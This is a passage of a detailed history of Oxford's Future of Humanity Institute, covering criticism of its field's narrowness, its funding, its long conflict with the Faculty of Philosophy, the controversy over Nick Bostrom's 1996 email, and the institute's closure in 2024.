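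In the forum discussion of the paper, several readers said that this was unfair to Bostrom. He calls it a hypothesis, says he is not sure it is true, and spends a long paragraph on how such a system could help tyrants. The authors answered that he had published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. In a magazine article, he had also urged people who could influence policing or global governance to consider fundamental changes. The authors were right that a thought experiment can have political effects. But they had written that Bostrom "argues for the need" for this surveillance, which leaves out the condition his argument depends on.

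As a remedy, they propose more democracy, with citizens' assemblies considering policies for reducing existential risk before governments adopt them, and a more varied group of researchers studying the subject. They rely partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed with a mathematical model that a diverse group can solve problems better than a less diverse one whose members are individually more accurate. A forum commenter objected that future generations cannot vote. Others thought assemblies might work for policy but not for research grants, because a majority is unlikely to back neglected and odd-sounding projects, as FHI was in 2005, and these sometimes turn out to matter most.

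### The evidence for a narrow field

Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys to argue that the techno-utopian approach is unrepresentative. In one, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. In the other, from 2007, 90% of 760 members of a transhumanist association were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. These figures make it likely that few people outside the field hold all three beliefs. They do not show how many people inside it do, because Cremer and Kemp did not survey its researchers. They also describe the field as fairly uniform in class, nationality, religion and other respects, but give no figures.

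They have better evidence of Bostrom's influence. By May 2021, two of his papers that defined existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper by Liu and others that proposed a different framework had 24. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and part of the gap is due to age, since Bostrom's papers came out in 2002 and 2013. Per year since publication, his papers had collected about 39 citations each and the 2018 paper about eight, which narrows the gap from more than fortyfold to nearly fivefold.

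Cremer and Kemp say that most of the field was in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. They list the billionaires who funded the main centres and note that some also held advisory positions. The paper describes this concentration of people and money but gives no case in which a donor changed a result or blocked a publication. They came closer to describing such a case in an accompanying forum post.

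### What happened to the critics

In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) called the paper the most emotionally draining she and Kemp had ever written. It went through 28 versions and more than twenty reviewers, about half of whom the pair had chosen as likely sceptics. Cremer wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some people, often senior scholars, had tried to stop them from publishing, largely for fear of offending funders such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked them in private but did not want to be named.

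Cremer added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear of funders was justified. Several funders quickly replied that it was not. MacAskill said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help find money for detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. The head of EA Funds was interested in funding such work. Someone from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy" and that the paper made some valid points.

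Cremer and Kemp later gave evidence against the fear of losing funding. They had asked the worried scholars to explain it and found their reasons unconvincing, and one of the two said that personal experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. A former CEA employee pointed out that CSER, where Kemp worked, did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no grant to lose. Cremer's colleagues at FHI were in a different position, because FHI had received about $20 million from Open Philanthropy.

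Fear of losing a grant could have kept researchers quiet even if no funder would have punished them. The authors kept the scholars' names private, so nobody else could check what they had said or how many of them there were. The published account is good evidence that some senior people were afraid, but it cannot show how common this was.

Later critics in the movement argued that the lack of other known cases proved little, since people who are afraid to publish don't produce papers. That is true, but the lack of cases isn't evidence of fear either. A better test is how funders act after someone publishes, and GPI provides one example. In June 2021 it published David Thorstad's first paper against strong longtermism. Open Philanthropy then made three more grants to GPI, worth $7.9 million in all. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to keep funding an institute that employed a persistent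 critic.

Thorstad was an easier critic to support, however, because he accepted most of the longtermists' assumptions and disputed their calculations. Cremer objected to the funders' power. Her post called for breaking up the large funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers, making funding decisions more transparent and giving ordinary members more control over grants. A foundation seems less likely to fund a campaign to break it up. One reader asked who was supposed to break up the large funders, since most of them were private foundations.

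Some critics simply thought the paper was bad. A commenter called Rubi said it covered too much, stated many objections without arguing for them and ignored the obvious replies. Rubi's example was the paper's treatment of "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The paper questions whether this approach is more practical than a ban, but does not discuss the case for it. The authors answered that they had wanted to list open questions, much as a research agenda does, and that nobody asks the field's best-known papers to address every possible reply. Rubi said addressing the most obvious ones would have been enough.

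Readers also learned later that Émile Torres, a former longtermist who was by then publicly attacking prominent longtermists, had originally been a co-author. One commenter thought this explained why some reviewers had taken the draft for a hostile attack. If so, part of the reaction may have been to Torres rather than to the argument.

The dispute with Rubi raises a more general problem. Funders should not have to pay for poor work, but a funder with strong opinions will tend to find arguments against those opinions weak. Several commenters thought that more funders would help, because a researcher rejected by one could try another. Rejection by five independent funders is also stronger evidence that a proposal is poor than rejection by one. Another commenter was less hopeful, arguing that funders who think alike are little better than a single one, and that funders who disagree deeply will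 end up paying for work that the others consider harmful. That drawback seems acceptable in a young field where nobody can yet check most of the answers.

The paper came out again in 2024 as a chapter in an anthology on global risk, where Cremer and Kemp repeated that the field's main approach did not represent most people's values.

Sandberg considered a related charge after FHI closed. He wrote that as activist movements shrink, the moderates sometimes leave while the hard core takes up ever more extreme positions to impress one another. He denied that FHI had done this. If its ideas had gone wrong, he thought, it was more likely because the staff had developed a shared model of the world and the future that "may have been in need for more constant challenge". Sandberg had spent eighteen years at the institute and remained proud of it, yet his explanation comes quite close to Cremer and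 Kemp's complaint. It also suggests a less sinister cause than pressure from donors, since people who like and respect each other, and talk every day for years, can come to share assumptions without anyone enforcing them.

### Cambridge, Berkeley and Boston

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, formerly the Singularity Institute, was older than FHI and was not part of a university, but it drew on the same small circle of people. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had belonged to the same transhumanist group as Bostrom and Sandberg, and later co-wrote research with Bostrom. Early research on AI risk was therefore not confined to Oxford, but MIRI was not a very independent check on FHI's assumptions.

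The Future of Life Institute near Boston depended at least as heavily on individual donors. Cremer and Kemp note that it began with Musk's $10 million and later launched a $25 million programme with support from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ether. Unlike FHI, it granted much of this money to researchers elsewhere, so its donors had influence well beyond its own staff.

CSER was the most different. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded it at the University of Cambridge in 2012. Its researchers studied AI and engineered pandemics, as FHI's did, but also published on biodiversity loss and schemes to cool the climate. In 2018 a group there proposed sorting catastrophes by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people do not prevent it. The proposal was close to what Cremer and Kemp wanted, and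 CSER had no grants from Open Philanthropy.

CSER's founders had broader interests from the start, which could explain why its ideas differed from those at Oxford just as well as its different funding could. CSER also had rich patrons, since Tallinn helped found it and Musk sat on its advisory board. The two universities shared people too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had been a senior member of FHI's staff before going to CSER, where he worked on the 2018 proposal. He read a draft of *Democratising Risk*, and its authors say he called it polemical several times. Someone at a centre with other funders and a wider range of topics could evidently dislike the paper for reasons unrelated to Open Philanthropy's money.

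The whole field therefore had rich donors and a small circle of researchers. Oxford was unusual because its two university institutes sat beside the charity that ran the movement's conferences, forum and student groups, and all three received money from the same large donor. Berkeley was perhaps the most similar, since MIRI had developed alongside the online forum LessWrong. CSER did not share its building with an organisation like CEA, and students could work there without first being involved in the movement.

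Sandberg came to value having several centres. He argued that a close-knit group is good at building a body of ideas, while separate groups can criticise each other and continue the work if one fails. He hoped for more organisations like FHI "but not thinking alike", and gave CSER and the Future of Life Institute as examples.

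## 2018–2022: The institute's dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy

The Faculty of Philosophy had more direct power over FHI than the donors whose influence worried Cremer and Kemp, because FHI could not hire anyone without the faculty. In late 2020, a year before *Democratising Risk* came out, FHI lost permission to hire or raise money, and it never recovered.

Nearly all the testimony about this dispute comes from people who worked at FHI. They disagree, and some blame Bostrom at least as much as the faculty. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined Ough's request for comment, and the university has said very little. Accounts of the faculty's motives are therefore mostly guesswork.

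### A teaching faculty and a research institute

Bostrom told Ough that the faculty had "a very different cultural mindset". He said the philosophers hire someone to teach ancient philosophy, and when that person retires forty years later, they hire someone else to teach the subject. This is a caricature, but the practice is sensible, because students need someone to teach them Plato every year and a faculty plans its posts around its courses. FHI had no courses and dropped subjects when they stopped looking useful, so it wanted to hire whoever seemed most promising at the time.

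FHI and the faculty also valued different kinds of work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Sandberg says that in the early years academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, so FHI tended to choose people whose work they would understand.

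Even after receiving large donations, FHI had to follow the university's hiring rules. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior person whose discipline belonged to another faculty. It was also very hard to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, such as a research post at an elite university, and he says this sometimes kept FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. These were serious obstacles for an institute that studied AI and pandemics and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers.

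Just before the pandemic, FHI had about forty staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Ough writes that it had outgrown the faculty, though he gives no figure for the faculty's size. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was the largest donation the faculty had ever received, but the philosophers may not have welcomed it, since it brought them more administration and no new teachers.

FHI had also lost some protection inside Oxford. Until 2016, about 60% of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, which is part of the university and encouraged its institutes to work across faculties. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, then became the main funder. It made FHI much richer but had no say in how Oxford was run.

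In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef, where old institutions have grown on top of one another and left gaps for colourful fish. He describes FHI as a fish that "grew too big for its hole" and could either stay there, vulnerable to predators, or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbours.

An academic from another department had the impression that the faculty's philosophers "didn't have much regard for" FHI, and a former FHI staff member wondered whether they were jealous. Neither Ough nor anyone he interviewed offers evidence of jealousy, and a faculty with ordinary worries about its workload could have behaved in much the same way.

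### The 308 emails and the COVID forecasts

One small grant required 308 emails, which FHI's staff jokingly made into a unit of work called "the Oxford". At five minutes per email, one Oxford is more than three working days. A large grant can justify that much work, but for a small one, the administrator's time may be worth a good part of the money, so an institute in this position has a reason to turn small grants down.

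A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI also lost a new hire because the faculty moved too slowly.

FHI's staff thought such delays led to deaths during the pandemic. Their main example is the forecasting project led by Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023. Kulveit gives a fuller account in *how we failed*, written with Gavin Leech. By June 2020 the team had estimates of how well different government measures slowed the virus and how its spread changed with the seasons. It also had skilled forecasters who could predict when governments would bring in new measures. Kulveit hoped to combine these to warn Western countries of new waves about three months ahead.

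The team needed between $100,000 and $500,000, and a large funder from outside the effective altruism movement offered about $100,000. Oxford could not accept the money in a way that would let the team pay outside forecasters in time. Kulveit tried to have a charity receive it instead, but the funder could not give to charities it had not vetted, and vetting one would have taken too long and cost too much for such a small donation. No effective altruist funder provided the money either.

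Kulveit therefore spreads the blame more widely than some colleagues did. *how we failed* describes both Oxford and the funder as inflexible, and does not suggest that anyone at the university was trying to harm FHI. Kulveit told Ough that the crisis moved faster than academic grants can. The attempt to use a charity also shows that bypassing the university did not guarantee quick money.

We can't know how much was lost. Kulveit thinks the model would probably have been the best of its kind, but admits to an obvious conflict of interest. Governments would also have had to act on the warnings. There was some reason to hope they would, since the first version of the project had reached officials in several countries.

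### The freeze

Several FHI staff told Ough that relations with the faculty worsened after Timpson became chair in 2018. The published accounts do not connect Timpson with any particular decision, and FHI's growth that year is another possible explanation for the timing. FHI received its largest grant in 2018 and started the Research Scholars Programme and its doctoral scholarships, which would have quickly increased the faculty's workload under any chair.

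By 2019 FHI's staff expected trouble. When they listed what might end the institute, many suggested some kind of administrative obstruction, including a hiring freeze. Bostrom remembers "more rules, dictated limitations, new procedures" from about this time. He told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020.

The freeze came in late 2020 and stopped FHI from hiring researchers, taking on new research scholars or raising money. FHI, in its closing statement, and Sandberg both attribute the freeze to the faculty, while Ough writes that the university imposed it. All three may mean the same decision, since the university employed FHI's staff but left recruitment to the faculty.

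Nobody at Oxford has publicly explained the freeze. Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed its purpose was to stifle FHI's work. An anonymous critic of Bostrom wrote in 2023 that the freeze was meant to last until FHI sorted out its administrative problems. On that account, the faculty was pressing FHI to reform and had not yet decided to get rid of it. The faculty negotiated occasional exceptions, which fits the critic's account slightly better, but a few exceptions would not have saved an institute that depended on constant hiring.

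The fundraising ban probably did less damage at first, because FHI still had much of its 2018 grant to spend. The hiring ban was far more serious, because Bostrom's system of short contracts depended on replacing people who left.

An institute that cannot hire can shrink quickly if its staff are on short contracts. Suppose it has forty people on three-year contracts, a third of which end each year. If it renews 30% of the expiring contracts, roughly FHI's rate, it will have about 31 people after one year and 21 after two. With two-year contracts, it will have 12 after two years. FHI could have tried to renew more contracts than usual, but people who know their institute cannot hire are more likely to look for other jobs. Sandberg writes in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

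By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. Its numbers had fallen partly because its AI governance team left in 2021. That summer it also lost Tanya Singh, who had held several of its senior administrative posts and sometimes worked 22 hours a day. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of Singh's hours. Seminars became rarer, and in the same year FHI became unable to update its website.

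### An appeal to the vice-chancellor

FHI tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to tell the vice-chancellor, who runs the university, that FHI should have more autonomy. FHI's staff told Ough that Oxford did not like this. Neither the exact request nor the vice-chancellor's reply is public.

FHI presumably hoped that Oxford would listen to a donor that had given so much. Even if the request was reasonable, it was risky, because the faculty could easily have thought FHI was using a donor's influence to avoid rules that everyone else had to follow. The university also had to consider that some of its other donors might want to negotiate special terms for the institutes they funded.

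FHI's problems with Bostrom's management came into the open in August 2021, when Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up and run the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies.

Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that he delegated badly and was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff. He also thought that Bostrom had harmed FHI by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university. Someone then passed the letter to the philosophy faculty. Ough, who has read the letter, calls its tone gentle and says that Cotton-Barratt was not responsible for the leak.

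Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but "a bit of a facepalm". He blamed the effective altruism movement's habit of extreme openness and said the letter "set us back administratively by about a year". That may be true, since a faculty that already thought FHI was badly run now had a senior member of FHI's staff saying so in writing. But Bostrom's complaint, at least as Ough reports it, is about the letter's effect and does not answer its criticisms. Cotton-Barratt said in 2024 that he had written the letter to help FHI improve, and that the world had "lost somewhere special".

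The letter is some of the best evidence about the dispute. Cotton-Barratt wrote it while FHI still had a chance of surviving, for readers who knew the institute well, and he had no obvious reason to take the faculty's side.

### FHI's share of the blame

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run FHI for four years from 2011, goes further than Cotton-Barratt. In a comment that Ough quotes, he wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

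When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh went to meet him, and then saw him once a month to discuss FHI's plans. Nearly all of them turned out to be possible, though sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. Skipping these steps had created a great deal of extra work for the administrator. Afterwards, he often worked overtime to help FHI meet its deadlines. One Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

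Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks an institute with strange ideas should try to be easy to work with in other ways. In his experience, Bostrom was stubborn about many things, including fonts and expensive cups, and treated too many disagreements with the university as battles to win. This used up goodwill that FHI later needed. He believes poor management of the relationship with the faculty was probably the biggest cause of FHI's closure.

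The university had its own complaints. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. According to Ough, FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, and the faculty ended up paying the monthly bill. These offences were small, but an employer has some responsibility for its staff when they travel, and it cannot easily secure messages on private accounts. Every lapse also made work for the faculty's administrators, who were probably already busy.

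Bostrom was hard to reach even for his own staff. He usually arrived in the afternoon and worked into the night. Singh knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years because interruptions seemed to ruin Bostrom's day. By all accounts, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. Solitude may well have been good for his books, but it must have left FHI with fewer friends among the philosophers when it needed defenders.

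Sandberg accepts much of this in the institute's final report. He writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times made serious mistakes because it misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. He says it should have found "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders". He also thinks FHI kept its informal way of working for too long as it grew and "somewhat failed" to create a structure in which people could delegate. These admissions are more credible because the report is otherwise proud of FHI and critical of the faculty.

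In the same report, however, Bostrom praises FHI's administrators by contrasting their calibre with that of "typical university administrators". He had good reason to admire people who worked so hard for so little, but if the faculty's own administrators sensed that he thought less of them, they were unlikely to go out of their way to help FHI.

Cremer told Ough that Bostrom had led autocratically and overridden signs that something was wrong. She thought stubbornness could be good in a philosopher but bad in the head of an institute that had to deal with politics.

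### How far better management would have helped

Ó hÉigeartaigh's success with the faculty came years before the freeze, when different people were involved and FHI was much smaller. He accepts that by the end both sides may have been too frustrated for the same approach to work, and he says Oxford behaved very badly at times. He compares the last years to a failing marriage, in which each side sees the worst in everything the other does.

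Others who did similar work put more of the blame on Oxford. The administrator who dealt with the 308 emails believes the university killed FHI after a years-long struggle, and that some of the people who kept the institute going damaged their health and family lives. Ó hÉigeartaigh agrees about the overwork but partly blames FHI, which he thinks praised its administrators for working absurd hours when it should have fixed the problems that made those hours necessary.

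Bostrom's defenders also argue that his stubbornness kept FHI independent, and that a more obliging director might have let the faculty push the institute towards safer subjects and more conventional people. Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agrees. He credits Bostrom with the courage to protect FHI's research, but wishes he had been more selective.

FHI could have filled in travel forms and used the right email system without changing its research. The hiring rules were different, because an institute that can appoint only people with conventional careers will end up doing more conventional work. Ó hÉigeartaigh seems clearly right about the administrative rules, but Bostrom had good reason to fight the hiring rules. By resisting both, FHI probably made it harder to win the more important argument, over hiring.

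GPI had the same faculty, main donor and building as FHI, yet it outlived FHI by more than a year. Its journal papers and academic training made its purpose easy for the faculty to see. A former CEA employee told Ough that the university had "a weird beef" with effective altruism that must come from a personal grudge, but if that were the main cause of FHI's trouble, GPI should have had at least as much.

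The comparison suggests that the faculty could accept a well-funded institute that studied the far future, provided that the institute was enough like the rest of the faculty. It doesn't show whether FHI's unusual research or its poor management did more harm, because GPI had different leaders as well as a different kind of work. It also doesn't show that the faculty treated FHI fairly.

### Plans to escape

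FHI's senior staff discussed several ways of saving the institute. Ough reports that none worked, but explains only two of the failures.

One plan was for Bostrom to remain in charge of research and hand over management to a chief executive. This would have directly addressed Cotton-Barratt's criticisms and given the faculty someone to talk to during office hours. It is unclear why this didn't happen. Hiring a chief executive from outside would have required an exception to the hiring freeze. Bostrom would also have had to give up control of an institute he had run since 2005, and Cotton-Barratt had already described him as a poor delegator. Even a very good manager could not have changed the university's rules, but might have persuaded the faculty to apply them more generously.

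FHI could also have joined an Oxford college, which might have let it leave the faculty while keeping its connection with the university. The college would have had to take responsibility for dozens of people on short contracts, most of them paid for by one foundation. No college is publicly known to have agreed.

FHI and the Faculty of Physics discussed the planned move, but it went no further. Physics is outside the Humanities Division, so FHI would have had new administrators at both the faculty and division levels. FHI's staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the move, though Ough reports this only as a suspicion. The physicists may instead have heard that FHI was difficult to deal with and wondered why they should look after an institute that employed so few physicists.

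The last option was to leave Oxford altogether. FHI's AI governance team had shown this was possible by leaving in 2021, but the senior staff were reluctant to give up their association with the university. A new organisation also could not automatically have taken the university's unspent grant money with it. FHI would have had to ask Open Philanthropy to fund the work again, though Open Philanthropy might well have agreed.

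FHI had more reason to stay at Oxford in 2019 than it did later. It then had about forty staff and plenty of money, and its problems with the faculty still looked as though they might pass. Each year of the freeze made Oxford less useful to FHI, but it also left fewer people who could start again somewhere else. Bostrom came to regret not closing FHI in 2019 or 2020.

In 2022, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who by then worked in Cambridge, was still talking to Oxford about possible solutions. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined FHI three years earlier, told Ough that it already felt as if the institute "was dying a slow death".

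## 2023–2024: The email, the investigation and the closure

By the start of 2023, FHI had been under the hiring freeze for more than two years. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed two months earlier. Bostrom then heard that someone was searching the archive of the Extropians, an online transhumanist group he had belonged to in the 1990s. Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism who had once been a co-author of *Democratising Risk*, had found a racist email Bostrom wrote there in 1996 and was likely to publish it.

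To get ahead of this, Bostrom published and repudiated the message in *Apology for an Old Email*, posted on his website and dated 9 January 2023. He does not use Twitter, so Sandberg posted a link there. Ough dates the link to 9 January, while the EA Forum post *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* gives 11 January.

### The email and the apology

Bostrom wrote the email at 23, while studying in London. The group was discussing offensive ways of communicating. He wrote that he liked blunt statements as long as they were correct, and liked them more the more repugnant they sounded. His example was the claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he thought this was true, because of what he had read about average IQ scores, but that he might be wrong about the facts. He denied disliking Black people or wanting anyone to treat them badly.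 He added that most people would hear the statement as plain hatred, and used a racial slur in spelling out what they would hear.

The student newspaper Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* also reported that Bostrom ended the message by saying this kind of bluntness suited the mailing list but might be less effective with outsiders, and could do "some personal damage". He was warning the others about how they expressed such claims, and did not withdraw the claim itself.

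In the apology he called the email disgusting and the slur repulsive, and said that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He thought it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive ability. He said that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area, and that he would leave the question to people who knew more. He rejected eugenics in the usual sense of the word, but broadly favoured giving parents wide choice over the genetic screening of embryos.

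The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* pointed out that Bostrom had not explicitly apologised for what he said about IQ, and that he had reprinted the slur in full. The sentence about genes made this worse, because many readers wanted to know whether he still believed a claim about Black people that he had once said he believed. Without that history, declining to answer a question outside his field would normally have been just academic caution.

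Some of his defenders asked which sentence in the apology was false. *Does EA understand how to apologize for things*, another forum post, argued that this was the wrong test because people judge an apology by how well it apologises, and called this one of the worst its author had seen. By that standard, the apology's paragraph on eugenics was a clear mistake, since the email had apparently not mentioned the subject.

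Bostrom may have included it because he expected his critics to bring up eugenics, and they did. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* mentioned his earlier concern about "dysgenic pressures", roughly the worry that less talented people might have more children. Torres and others took the email and the apology as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics underlies longtermism. The email is good evidence of what Bostrom thought at 23, but much weaker evidence about longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill's case for longtermism, for instance, uses no premise about race or heredity.

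The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" in a statement that drew 155 comments on the forum. *I support Bostrom* argued that it was not useful to judge him by something he wrote decades ago as a student and no longer endorsed. One reader replied that the problem was the apology itself. If this was the best one Bostrom could honestly write, given the likely damage to his work, the reader thought it reflected badly on him as a "grand strategist for humanity".

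Students had the most direct complaint about the email. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a Black student of classics and philosophy, told Cherwell it terrified her that someone who could have taught her, or taught her teachers, would casually suggest that her race made her less intelligent. She felt the philosophy department was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. Joyce Ekakoro, who was studying philosophy, politics and economics, said the email had tainted her time at Oxford.

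On 13 January the Faculty of Philosophy published a statement rejecting the views in the email and in "their recent apology", as well as the "abhorrent language" of the original email. The chair of the faculty board emailed the statement to every philosophy student, and the faculty planned a meeting with them about racial equity. The university condemned Bostrom's views "in the strongest terms possible" and said it and the faculty were investigating.

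### Seven months without a director

The university suspended Bostrom during the investigation. Ough does not say when the suspension began, but it lasted at most seven months. Bostrom was not allowed to contact his colleagues or do any work connected with FHI, and a former colleague described him as "an extreme stickler for rules". When his staff asked the university what would happen to the institute, it refused to discuss this because it was a matter for the director, Bostrom, whom it had forbidden to speak to them.

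FHI had been losing staff for two years and was very poorly placed to lose its director, Bostrom. Any plan to leave the faculty also needed his agreement.

The investigation ended on 10 August 2023, when a representative of the university wrote to Bostrom that "we do not consider you to be a racist". The representative added that Bostrom did not hold racist views and that his apology had been sincere. The university was also encouraged that he had begun to reflect on what had happened and educate himself. Bostrom added this passage to his apology page and returned to his official duties.

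The university has not published the letter, and Bostrom's excerpt has a gap in the middle. The part he quotes clears him over his beliefs and the sincerity of his apology, but does not address whether the apology was a good one or whether he should continue to run an institute. In early 2023, an anonymous critic on the EA Forum had argued that he should give up the directorship and stay on as a researcher, and had predicted that the hiring freeze would last as long as he was in charge. He remained in charge, and the freeze stayed in place.

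### From the last contracts to the closure

Within about four months of the letter, the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. The Future of Humanity Institute and Sandberg both date the decision to late 2023, but neither gives a day or a reason. Sandberg writes that the faculty "announced" it, so at least some staff must have known their jobs were ending.

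They did not necessarily know when the institute itself would end. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, told Ough that "we were in this weird limbo for ages". In March 2024 a university IT worker interrupted Hammond at a desk in Trajan House to say that FHI was closing and that the computer would have to go back. Hammond wasn't surprised to hear it from the IT department, because that seemed typical of how the university was communicating by then.

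Bostrom was working on a book in a chalet in the Alps, and he went back to it after the closure. He had expected the faculty to "let us bleed out", with people leaving one by one as their contracts expired, and he told Ough that the closure came as a relief.

The staff had enough notice to write their own history of the institute. Oxford's research archive received Sandberg's final report on 12 April, four days before the university closed the institute. Sandberg handed in a laptop, and *Thoughts at the End of an Era* describes this as losing part of an "extended mind". The university told the other organisations in Trajan House not to use FHI's empty room. Toby Ord invited the remaining staff and some friends to the Holly Bush pub for what they now call the wake. In his eulogy he said that FHI's death had been "over-determined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. Afterwards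 he put the closing statement on the website.

### What Oxford said

The university gave the press at least two statements, neither of which gave a reason for the closure. The Oxford Times printed one, in which a spokesperson said that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and added: "After such consideration, the decision was made to close the Future of Humanity Institute." The spokesperson also recognised FHI's contribution to an "emerging field" and said that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue this work.

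The other, warmer statement called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team, according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. Daily Nous, a philosophy profession blog, received much the same text, which a contributor to the forum thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* called a "non-statement".

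Bostrom says the university also told him privately that it lacked the "operational bandwidth", or administrative capacity, to manage FHI. He says he asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university said it had not. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom's account, but Oxford has not confirmed it either.

### How the press told it

The Guardian put Musk in its headline and revisited the scandals of the effective altruism movement. Ough thought it made too much of a single donation. In a statement to the paper, Bostrom blamed a growing "pressure to conform" within a faculty where most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers, and called the result "a death by bureaucracy".

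Cherwell's headline used Torres's phrase "eugenics on steroids". The article mentioned the email and the fraud case against Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and described the £1 million grant that FHI had shared with CSER in 2015 as a donation from Musk. It also quoted Sandberg's admission that FHI had not invested enough in university politics.

404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quoted FHI's explanation at length. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity*, a commentary from opponents of human genetic enhancement, openly welcomed the closure and called the institute's ideas "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies".

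FHI's staff left the email and the suspension out of their accounts of the closure. The institute's closing statement goes from the freeze in 2020 to the contracts in late 2023. So does Sandberg's account of the final years, in which he blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, he asks why the institute closed and answers that it "did not fit in with the surrounding administrative culture".

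The freeze began about two years before the scandals over the email and FTX, so they cannot have started FHI's decline. A newspaper report that mentions the closure alongside the scandals but barely mentions the freeze encourages readers to assume that the scandals caused the closure. A history of the institute should still mention that its director was suspended for several months in its second-to-last year. Ough's account is more useful because it covers both the freeze and the scandal, though most of his sources worked at FHI.

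Bostrom had once been fonder of Oxford's bureaucracy. In a 2018 poem, which Sandberg prints at the end of the report, he complained of a thousand meetings, emails and rules, but wrote that the university's "magisterial inefficiency" left hiding places where something as odd as FHI could grow. Shortly before the closure, admirers used AI to set the poem to music as a farewell.

### Four explanations and the dates

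**Administrative breakdown.** The reason Oxford reportedly gave Bostrom fits the early history well but the closure itself less well. The 308 emails, the freeze and the loss of FHI's own administrators all came before 2023. An institute with forty staff and constant hiring is a heavy load for a philosophy faculty, but FHI was much smaller by 2024 and should have been less work. Even a small institute, though, needs accounts, contracts and somebody who is responsible for it, and the faculty was now doing more of this itself.

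Within four months, Oxford announced a similar project in the same faculty, the Human-Centered AI Lab, and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI. Ough assumes that the university designed the lab to replace FHI, with new staff and more classical philosophy. A new donor might have paid for the lab's administration, so the two cases may not be fully comparable. Still, the faculty seems to have lacked capacity for FHI in particular.

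The reputational damage from the email could have hastened the closure, even if no one gave it as a reason. The faculty had told every philosophy student that it rejected Bostrom's views, and had promised to work on racial equity. Continuing to house his institute would have been awkward after that, even once the university had cleared him. FHI also could not negotiate for itself for much of 2023.

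The university's denial that it closed FHI because of the email is weak evidence, since it had a reason to deny a connection whether or not there was one. It had found in August that Bostrom was not a racist, so telling him a few months later that it was closing his institute over the same email would have looked like punishing him for something it had just cleared him of. But no document shows a connection, and the university let him return to his post, which it need not have done if it mainly wanted to be rid of him. FTX's collapse embarrassed people close to effective altruism, but nobody has produced evidence that the faculty discussed it in relation to FHI.

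The contracts may explain the timing better than the scandal does. A three-year contract signed just before the freeze, in the autumn of 2020, would have run out in the autumn of 2023. The faculty would then have had to decide what to do about it even if nobody had found the email. This is only a possibility, because senior researchers such as Sandberg and Ord had been at FHI far longer and the dates of their last contracts are not public. But it makes the short gap between the investigation and the decision on contracts weak evidence that one led to the other.

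**Bostrom's management.** The timing also fits this explanation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaints go back to 2011, and Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter reached the faculty in 2021. Some people saw Bostrom's apology as another example of poor management, because the matter affected everyone at FHI and he had published a statement about race in a form that many of his allies thought disastrous. An FHI alumnus told Ough that the apology was "insensitive".

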